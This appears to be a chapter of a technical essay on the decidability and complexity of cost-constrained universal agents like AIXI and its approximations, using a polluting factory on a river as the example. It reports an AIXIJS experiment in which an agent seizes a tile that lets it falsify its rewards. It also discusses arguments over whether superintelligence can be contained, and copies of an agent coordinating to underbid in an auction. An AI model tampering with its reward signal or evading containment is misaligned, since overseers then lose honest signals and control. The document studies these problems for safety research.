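Let $P$ be any computer program, and imagine a river where dirty production is harmless until $P$ stops and costs 1 per step from then on. This river is easy to simulate, because finding the cost at step $t$ only requires running $P$ for $t$ steps and checking whether it has stopped. If a factory always runs dirty, its total cost eventually passes a limit of 500 if $P$ stops, and stays at 0 if $P$ runs forever. An algorithm that could determine, for every river and every policy, whether the total ever passes 500 would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. The difficulty can also lie in the policy, for example when a factory on an ordinary river runs clean until $P$ stops and dirty afterwards.

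Suppose the program $P$ searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. If the axioms are consistent, $P$ never stops and the factory never does any harm, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove this from those axioms.

Checking the total cost so far remains easy, since it takes only addition. A program can also check any fixed period by going through every possible history. If the policy does not randomise and each step has two possible percepts, a period of 40 steps has about 1.1 trillion possible histories, which is a lot but not impossible to check.

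Proving that a particular policy is safe is also often easy. On the river with $P$, always running clean has zero cost, whatever $P$ does. To allow some dirty production, a designer can let the agent choose freely and add a controller that blocks dirty production once the total cost is above 499. If clean production adds no cost and each dirty step adds at most 1, the total never exceeds 500. This proof holds for any agent, including AIXI or a program that nobody understands, as long as the real river meets both conditions.

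In a random world, a program can estimate the probability of a breach by calculating it for the first hundred steps, then the first thousand, and so on. These estimates rise towards the true probability, so a designer who stops early may underestimate the risk but will never overestimate it.

### A margin below the ceiling

Expected discounted cost is easier to check, because discounting limits how much the distant future can add. Let $C$ be a policy's expected discounted cost in a computable world and $C_T$ the part that comes from the first $T$ steps. Since costs lie between 0 and 1,

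$$C_T\;\le\;C\;\le\;C_T+\gamma^{T}.$$

If $C_T+\gamma^T$ is at most the budget $b$ for some $T$, the policy is within its budget. Take $b=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.99$. If $C$ is 0.29, looking 459 steps ahead is enough to show that the policy is within budget, and if $C$ is 0.299, 688 steps are enough. If $C$ is exactly 0.3, this test may never succeed, and $C_T$ never rises above 0.3 to show that the policy is over budget.

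No test can always tell whether a policy costs exactly 0.3 or slightly more, even when a program can calculate the cost $C$ to any precision. For example, a policy might cost 0.3 plus a small amount added when $P$ stops, if it ever does. The later $P$ stops, the less the extra cost counts, so a program can still calculate $C$ to any precision. But a test that could tell whether $C$ is more than 0.3 would show whether $P$ ever stops, which would again solve the halting problem.

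The designer therefore needs a margin. A test can always give an answer if it must accept every policy with a cost of up to 0.29 and reject every policy with a cost above 0.3, but may do either for policies in between.

A margin does not help with a lifetime limit or a long-run average. On the river with $P$, the factory that always runs dirty has an average cost of either 0 or 1 and a total cost of either zero or infinity. No algorithm can tell for every $P$ which it will be, even though the two outcomes are so far apart.

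A universal agent uses its mixture to estimate even discounted costs, so the error in its estimates is unknown. If the cost ceiling has a margin, the agent's verdict on whether a policy meets it eventually stops changing, though nobody can tell when. If there is no margin, the verdict on a policy whose cost is exactly at the ceiling may never stop changing.

### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use a similar reduction to argue that no algorithm can contain a superintelligent machine. They imagine a perfect checker that takes any program and its input, predicts whether running the program will harm people, and blocks it if so. They then describe a program that runs an arbitrary program $P$ in isolation and then carries out a harmful act. This program harms people if and only if $P$ stops, so the checker would solve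 the halting problem. To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine can simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, can contain any program. In the 2021 journal version, they conclude that "total containment" is impossible in principle.

Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that, in practice, people watching the checker would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the machine.

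In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied that the argument concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is quite predictable, it points out, and researchers have proved an entire operating system correct. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' use of Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. It argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine's traits are decidable.

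One example in the 2016 paper now supports CSER's side. Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 machines, each with five working states, that experts believed would run forever, though they could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the question for all five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, even though no algorithm can settle it for machines of every size.

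Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of the reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a machine restricted in this way could not help with problems like epidemics or climate change. This is a serious objection if safety has to follow from the machine's own reasoning, which may depend on anything it learns. The objection is weaker against the valve controller, which restricts what the agent can do to the river but not how it reasons.

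An imperfect checker could have a deadline and block every program it has not proved safe by then. It would always give an answer, which deals with Rahwan's problem, and it would never approve a harmful program, provided its model of the world was right. The halting argument shows that any such checker must also block some safe programs, but it does not show how many safe programs that people want to run would be blocked.

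### Other universal agents on the river

If a second AIXI is upstream, the first one's mixture leaves it out because AIXI is not computable. Widening the mixture's class does not necessarily help, since the best policy for an agent with beliefs over the wider class may lie outside that class too.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer named the missing condition a grain of truth in 1993. In the version that Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use for agents that know the game, a class of policies satisfies it if two things hold:

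- Whichever policies from the class the other agents follow, each agent's beliefs give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality.
- A best policy given those beliefs also belongs to the class.

Small classes of policies can meet this condition. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. One such class contains the policies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the opponent to defect from round 10 does best to defect from round 9, and that policy is also in the class. But these players can learn almost nothing about anyone who behaves differently.

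Large classes run into an infinite regress. Suppose the factory secretly discharges waste through its north or south pipe each night, and an inspector can check only one pipe. The factory could predict the inspector by running the inspector's program. But if that program predicts the factory by running the factory's program, the two programs run each other forever.

A reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, gets around this. It is an imaginary device that programs can ask whether a given program, on a given input, will produce a given output with a probability above $p$. It answers "yes" if the probability is above $p$, "no" if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly $p$. The programs being asked about may also consult the oracle.

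Suppose the factory's program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to choose the north pipe, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. An ordinary predictor would be wrong whatever it answered. The reflective oracle answers "yes" half the time. The program then chooses north with probability exactly one half, so both answers are allowed. If a program might never finish, the oracle also assigns the missing probability to some output, so the probabilities add up to one.

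Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to construct a large class with a grain of truth. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, this work did not fully solve the problem as Kalai and Lehrer had posed it. Their 2025 paper solves it with a class that contains every computable policy and the best policies for agents with beliefs over the class. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approach the whole construction.

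Wyeth and colleagues prove two convergence results. Bayesian agents that know the game and play it repeatedly end up playing almost as in a Nash equilibrium. For example, a short-sighted factory and inspector would each end up choosing a pipe more or less at random. If the agents know neither the game nor that other agents exist, but use Thompson sampling, the probability that an agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply to the others approaches 1.

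The VCG protocol is a game of this kind if the river is computable, the agents round their reports to finitely many values, and the designer rescales their utilities to lie between 0 and 1. Agents that use Thompson sampling would then learn to make reports that are nearly best for them, given what the others report. This would not guarantee that they report honestly, since they could still settle into an equilibrium where they all bid low. Their exploration might also kill off the fish before the charges are right.

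All the agents must also use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. A platform could perhaps supply one approximate oracle to every agent it hosts, but it could not make agents hosted elsewhere use it.

### Agents that predict themselves

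An ordinary universal agent treats its own policy as separate from the world it predicts. Meulemans and colleagues study embedded agents, which predict their own actions along with their percepts. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole "universes" that include the agent, so its choice can be evidence about what similar agents will choose. A universal prior encourages this kind of reasoning because one description can serve for two similar agents, which gives universes containing them shorter programs and therefore more weight.

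An embedded agent that expects its copy to make the same choice can take account of the harm it does to that copy. Suppose two identical factories stand on opposite shores of a lake. A factory earns 0.8 by running dirty and 0.5 by running clean, but running dirty costs the other factory 0.5. Each gains 0.3 by running dirty, whatever the other does, so two ordinary agents both run dirty and end up with 0.3 each. The embedded agent compares 0.3 for both running dirty with 0.5 for both running clean, so it runs clean without any charge for the harm. If dirty production harms only the people who fish in the lake, this reasoning doesn't protect them, because their actions don't mirror the factories' choice.

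The same reasoning can make a charge ineffective. Suppose a VCG auction sells one permit that is worth 10 to each of two identical machines. If both bid 10, the winner pays 10 and neither gains anything. If both bid 0, one of them gets the permit for nothing, so each gains 5 on average. An ordinary agent takes the other's bid as given and can't gain by bidding less than 10. An embedded agent that expects its copy to match its bid will bid 0. The proof that honest bidding is optimal relies on the others' bids being fixed, but for this agent they vary with its own.

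Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give their universal embedded agents a grain of truth, and prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Whether two machines run clean together or underbid together therefore depends partly on how alike they believe they are, and the designer of a charge may have no way to observe those beliefs.

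## The distance from universal agents to practical algorithms

The factory on the river needs a controller that a real computer can run, which rules out AIXI because it is not computable. A computable replacement may take too long to choose each action, need too much experience before it chooses well, or lack the guarantee that made AIXI worth imitating.

These problems can occur separately. Suppose the operators of an upstream dam announce water releases in a code that anyone could read after factoring a very large number. Hutter points out that such messages are easy for AIXI, since the decoding rule is short and there is little to learn, but finding the factors takes an enormous amount of computing. In contrast, if a treatment tank switches on only after a secret sequence of valve settings, choosing the next sequence to try takes almost no computing, but the factory may run for centuries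 before it finds the right one.

### A time limit for AIXI

Hutter's own answer to the computing problem is AIXI*tl*, which competes only with programs of at most $l$ bits that use at most $t$ units of computing time per action. It works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it goes through every string of $l_P$ bits and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates the reward it can expect.
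2. It discards the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step it runs all the remaining programs. Each one proposes an action and states how much reward it expects. A program that runs out of time gets a claim of zero.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest claim.

AIXI*tl* follows the program with the highest estimate of its own future reward, among programs within the limits for which a proof of at most $l_P$ bits shows that they never overestimate that reward. Each action takes computing time of order $2^l\,t$, after a preparation of order $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$. If $l=100$, about the length of a dozen typed characters, and each program runs for a microsecond, a single action takes about 40 quadrillion years. Hutter expects a direct implementation to work in toy environments at best.

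Hutter also lists ways in which the agent could miss a good policy. There may be no proof that the policy chooses well, or the proof may be too long. Because a different program can be selected at each step, the selected program also has to continue plans that other programs began.

AIXI*tl* has no term for cost, and adding one is difficult. A program can support its claim about expected reward by simulating some of the possible worlds and adding up the reward it earns there, since including more worlds can only raise the total. But including more worlds can only raise the expected cost too, so the same calculation can show that a policy exceeds a budget but generally can't show that it stays within one.

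### A mixture of trees

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first version of AIXI that an ordinary workstation could run. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees. In each tree, the agent follows the most recent bits of the history, newest first, branching left or right at each bit until it reaches a leaf. The leaf stores counts of what came next on earlier visits. If those counts are eight healthy fish counts and one poor one, the probability of another healthy count is $(8+\tfrac12)/(9+1)=0.85$.

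Nobody knows in advance how many bits matter, so the agent averages over all trees up to a depth $D$, with more weight on smaller ones. A method called context tree weighting does this without listing the trees. Every node of the full tree stores the probability that its own counts would have given to the data, and combines it with the results of the two branches below:

$$P_{\text{node}}=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{own counts}}+\tfrac12\,P_{\text{left}}\,P_{\text{right}}.$$

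A new bit changes the counts only along one path from the root to a leaf, so the update takes time proportional to $D$, even though the number of trees grows doubly exponentially with $D$.

A practical algorithm must also approximate AIXI's planning. With two actions and ten possible percepts, looking ten steps ahead means comparing about ten trillion futures. MC-AIXI-CTW instead simulates a sample of them one at a time, favoring actions that did well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried, and averages the results. With enough simulations, the averages converge to the true values under its model.

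Sampling is risky when harm is rare. Suppose a dirty step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous spill, and the agent's model has this probability exactly right. If the agent simulates the step 500 times, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of the simulations includes a spill and the agent plans as if one could not happen. With 25,000 simulations, the chance is still 8 per cent.

The agent's mixture also excludes every world whose next percept depends on something more than $D$ bits back. If an action and a percept together take eight bits, a depth of 96 covers twelve steps. Metal that settled in the mud ten years ago lies far outside that window, and more data will not help, because no tree in the mixture can represent the metal's effect on the next percept. Veness and colleagues write that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real-world images or sound.

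Their performance result assumes that the world's rules never change, that only a fixed number of recent steps matter, and that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Under these conditions, the average reward should approach the best possible as the agent's lifetime grows. They say that the argument is not completely rigorous, because their trees have continuous parameters and the theorem covers only countable classes. If the designer subtracts a large enough penalty for harm from the reward, a low average cost should follow, but a limit on the cost over the agent's whole lifetime does not. Because the result assumes that the agent can always recover, it also doesn't cover the extinction of the fish.

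The running program departs from even these assumptions. Planning over its whole lifetime would take too much computation, so it uses a short fixed horizon and compensates with random actions. In a version of the video game Pacman with about $10^{60}$ possible states, it acted at random with a probability that started at 0.9999 and was multiplied by 0.99999 at each step. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. In the river example, with one clean and one dirty setting, the same schedule would make about 1,000 of the first 1,005 steps random, and about 500 of those would be dirty.

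Approximation does not remove the incentive to falsify a signal, either. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) ran small versions of AIXI and its relatives in a web browser. One grid contained a tile that let the agent alter its own percepts so that every reward looked maximal. The agent searched for the real source of reward until the tile came within its planning horizon of six steps. It then went straight to the tile and stopped doing anything useful.

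### Models that arrive later

An agent with a fixed set of models can never learn anything that all of them leave out. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, let a person add new models while the agent is running. Their trees can branch on the answer to any yes-or-no question about the history, such as whether the factory has run dirty on more than a fifth of the last hundred days. With $D$ such questions, one tree structure takes time proportional to $D$ to compute an exact mixture over $2^{(2^D)}$ models, a number with 309 digits when $D$ is ten.

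The agent DynamicHedgeAIXI combines several of these mixtures. It multiplies each mixture's weight by the probability that mixture gave to the reward the agent received. A new mixture has no record, so it starts with the weight it would have if it had predicted as well as the whole agent so far. When memory runs out, a new mixture replaces an old one.

The agent scores its models only on how well they predict reward. If the agent pays nothing to pollute, a model that predicts the fish will die gets no more weight than one that leaves the fish out. In Ng and colleagues' version for the VCG protocol, each model must also predict the agent's payments, and the agent submits its estimated values to the mechanism instead of acting on them. Harm then affects the weights, but only to the extent that somebody reports it and the mechanism charges for it.

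Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts between them. The agent could vaccinate or quarantine the people most central to the network, and it lost reward for every positive test and for the measures themselves. It received a new model every 4,000 steps. In the first model, only 5 per cent of the questions came from a list known to be informative, and that share rose by five percentage points with each new model. The learning curves stayed flat until useful questions arrived, a period when people would have been falling ill in a real epidemic. The agent then did far better than two older methods that had access to the same questions.

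The theorem behind the agent bounds the error in its value estimates, relative to the best sequence of models it has received. For a look-ahead of $H$ steps, $k$ changes of model, $N$ models in all and rewards of at most 1, the squared errors add up to at most $4kH^3\ln N$ in expectation. With $H=459$, $N=100$ and one change, this bound is too loose to constrain the errors in roughly the first 8,400 steps. The theorem also doesn't limit cost, and if no model includes a question about the mud, even the best available sequence is wrong about the mud. Ng and colleagues note that these trees can represent every computable world if the logical language for the questions is rich enough. But someone still has to ask the right question, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues name this burden on the human expert as a key limitation.

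### Planning when the model is known

Suppose the agent has finished learning and its model of the river is correct. How hard it is to plan within a limit depends on the kind of limit.

When the budget is on expected cost and the list of states is finite, the linear program described earlier gives the best policy. For a river with 1,000 states and two actions, the program has 2,000 unknowns, which is a routine size. In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs, one whose number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints, not on how many digits the numbers have. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

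The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerned how the simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges of a many-dimensional solid. In the factory's program, each corner corresponds to a policy. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that the conjecture is false, so no polynomial bound on the shortest route between two corners holds for every solid. This does not affect the new algorithm's guarantee.

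However, the linear program needs a list of states. If the next percept can depend on the entire history, every history may be a separate state. With two actions and two percepts, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps.

A limit on the cost that actually occurs is harder even in a tiny world. Suppose the factory can accept any of three jobs, and total harm must never exceed 10:

| Job | Earnings | Harm |
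|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 5 |

Job A earns the most per unit of harm, but if the factory takes it, no other job fits within the limit, and the factory earns 10. The best choice is B and C, which together earn 14. If the limit applied only to expected harm, the factory could take the jobs in order of earnings per unit of harm, accepting A for certain and B with probability 0.8. It would earn 15.6 on average, and in four cases out of five it would cause a harm of 11.

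Choosing among many such jobs is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. McMahan and Zhu use the knapsack problem to prove that planning under a strict limit is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness. With two limits, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. For example, the factory might have to keep harm to at most 100 units while treating at least 100 units of waste.

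The difficulty comes from the precision of the costs. If every cost is a whole number and the limit is 500, a planner can add the running total to the state, which makes the problem at most 501 times larger. If costs have nine decimal places, there may be hundreds of billions of possible totals. McMahan and Zhu round the totals down. This keeps the full reward and makes the computing time manageable, but the policy may exceed the limit by a small chosen amount. They can also enforce the limit strictly, but the guarantee on reward is then weaker.

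Hidden states make planning harder. If the factory's sensors do not show how many fish are left, planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, even without a cost limit. That puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes everything in NP. If the number of steps is not fixed, some questions become undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every finite world with hidden states, whether some policy gives the factory a better than even chance of ever reaching a state where it can safely shut down.

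### How much experience it takes

The treatment tank shows why experience can be scarce even when computing is unlimited. Suppose the factory picks one of two valve settings each day, and the tank checks each block of 20 days separately, switching on only if the settings match the right sequence. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and a failed block rules out only one, so even the best agent needs about 524,000 blocks on average, or about 29,000 years.

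The agent can predict this world almost perfectly by expecting the tank to stay off. Adding the secret sequence to the description of the river takes about 20 bits, which raises the ceiling on the universal mixture's total squared error by only $20\ln2$, or about 14. In general, if $k$ bits separate the true world from its rivals, the ceiling on prediction errors grows in proportion to $k$, but the number of attempts needed to act well can grow like $2^k$. Since $k$ has no upper limit in the class of all computable worlds, no fixed amount of experience is enough for all of them.

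The task is so slow because the agent gets no daily feedback. If a gauge showed after each day whether the setting was right, the agent could learn the whole sequence in a single block. In a finite Markov world, the agent sees the state it has reached, which provides this kind of feedback. This is why the earlier bounds for those worlds are polynomial in the number of states.

The same calculation applies to a sequence of settings that kills the fish instead of saving them. An agent that learned only by trial would need as many blocks to find that sequence, and would kill the fish in finding it.

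Veness and colleagues measured how much experience and search their agent used to get close to the best possible reward on several small tasks:

| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
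| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

Poker took 200 times as much experience as the tiger task but only about a hundredth of the search time. These figures describe one agent, and a better one might need less. Still, if the factory took one step per day, it would need 68 years to gather as much experience as the tiger task took, and almost 14,000 years to gather as much as poker took.

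In the tiger task, the agent can listen, for a small penalty, or open one of two doors. One door hides gold, which gives a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, which gives a penalty of 100. A random action finds the tiger one time in three. The program treats the tiger as an ordinary negative reward, and nothing limits how often the agent may meet it while it learns.

An agent can also use more experience to save computing time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* compares MC-AIXI-CTW with a computable version of its own agent, which predicts its future reward directly and does no search. In eight runs on each of three small games, the new agent got more reward in the same running time, but it took 100,000 steps where the older agent took 10,000. This is a good trade in a simulator, where extra steps matter little, but a bad one on the river, where each step is a day of discharge.

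The practical algorithm loses part of the theorem's guarantee. The experiments kept the rate of random actions at or above 0.01. With $\gamma=0.9$, the theorem caps that rate at $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10 = 0.01\varepsilon$, so the accepted shortfall $\varepsilon$ must be at least 1. Since values lie between 0 and 1, every policy meets that standard.

### Constrained neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning replaces trees and tables with a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters, and changes the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction seems to improve the reward. There are two common ways to add a budget.

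Lagrangian methods use a moving charge, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do, but the policy now changes gradually too. Take the earlier example with a budget of 0.3, where $x$ is the share of risky steps and $\lambda$ is the charge. Each update adds $\eta(1-\lambda)$ to $x$ and $\eta(x-0.3)$ to $\lambda$. While $\lambda$ is below 1, $x$ keeps rising. By the time $\lambda$ reaches 1, $x$ is above 0.3, so $\lambda$ keeps rising past 1. Starting from $x=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.8$, with very small updates, $x$ swings between 0.1 and 0.5 forever. Larger updates make the swings grow, and with $\eta=0.1$ they double about every 140 updates until $x$ reaches 0 or 1.

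The average of $x$ over a full small swing is 0.3, as the budget requires. But a designer who stops training and installs the network gets only the last policy, whose cost may be 0.5, two-thirds above the budget. Damping the charge can shrink the swings, but a proof of this for a one-parameter example does not cover a network with millions of parameters.

Trust-region methods limit how far the policy may move in one update. They estimate from recent data how a small change would affect reward and cost, and choose the change that promises the most reward while the estimated cost stays within budget. Suppose that in every situation the new policy acts differently from the old one with probability at most $\alpha$. In the worst case, the first different action leads from no cost at all to a cost of 1 per step forever. The discounted cost can then rise by at most

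$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the possible rise is 0.50, so changing one action in a hundred could use up any reasonable budget. To keep the possible rise below 0.01, $\alpha$ must be about 0.0001, which makes learning very slow. Practical methods generally limit the average change over the situations in their recent data, so the policy may change much more in rare situations, such as a drought.

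A network that met its budget exactly could still break a lifetime limit. Shrinking the budget until the limit holds would prevent this, but McMahan and Zhu show that the resulting policy may earn arbitrarily less reward than it could.

The methods with zero constraint violation during learning rely on a known safe policy and on uncertainty estimates that shrink at a known rate. When the states fit in a table, an agent can base these estimates on how often it has tried each action in each state. A neural network has no such count for a new situation, and its output there depends on how it happens to generalise.

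Designers can fall back on testing. If a trained policy completes $n$ independent test runs without a breach, they can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a breach per run is below about $3/n$. Supporting a limit of one in a thousand therefore takes 3,000 runs without a breach, and one in a million takes three million. This method needs no theorem about learning and works just as well for a language-model agent whose limit is only a sentence in its instructions. However, the tests must resemble the real river, and the policy must behave the same way there as it did in testing.

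### Do neural networks inherit the theorems?

One argument for closing the gap is that a large neural network already approximates Solomonoff's universal mixture. Suppose a designer generates training data by running a vast number of random programs, and trains a network to predict each next symbol. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next symbol. The mixture of those programs has the lowest possible average loss, so a network that came close to this minimum would predict much as the mixture does. The argument is weaker for networks trained on human writing, since people do not write by running random programs. But human writing reflects a wide range of regularities, and a network that compresses it well must have captured many of them.

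Some of the theory would carry over. Veness and colleagues prove a version of the prediction bound for imperfect models: the total squared error is at most the model's total excess loss compared with the true distribution. If a network's excess loss is 0.01 per step, its average squared error is at most 0.01. Over a million steps, however, the bound on the total error grows to 10,000, while the universal mixture's total error never exceeds a fixed limit.

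No network can have such a ceiling in every computable world. A trained network is a program, so another program can run it and simulate a river whose fish count each day is whichever of two outcomes the network assigns the lower probability. The network then gives the actual outcome a probability of at most one half every day, so its squared error never falls below 0.5 per step. This holds even if the network keeps learning from experience, because its learning rule is part of the program being run.

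That river is contrived, and a designer may reasonably ignore it. The guarantees about harm face a more practical obstacle, because they depend on probabilities too small for training to get right. The Golden Handcuffs agent avoids an unprecedented spill because its mixture gives a tiny probability, say $2^{-30}$, to worlds in which the spill brings a huge penalty. A network that gave those worlds no probability would predict slightly better on any history without a spill, by about a billionth of a unit of loss. No realistic test would detect the difference, and training on such histories would, if anything, push the network towards giving those worlds no probability. But the agent multiplies that tiny probability by a penalty of two billion, and if the probability were zero, the agent would have no reason to leave the valve shut.
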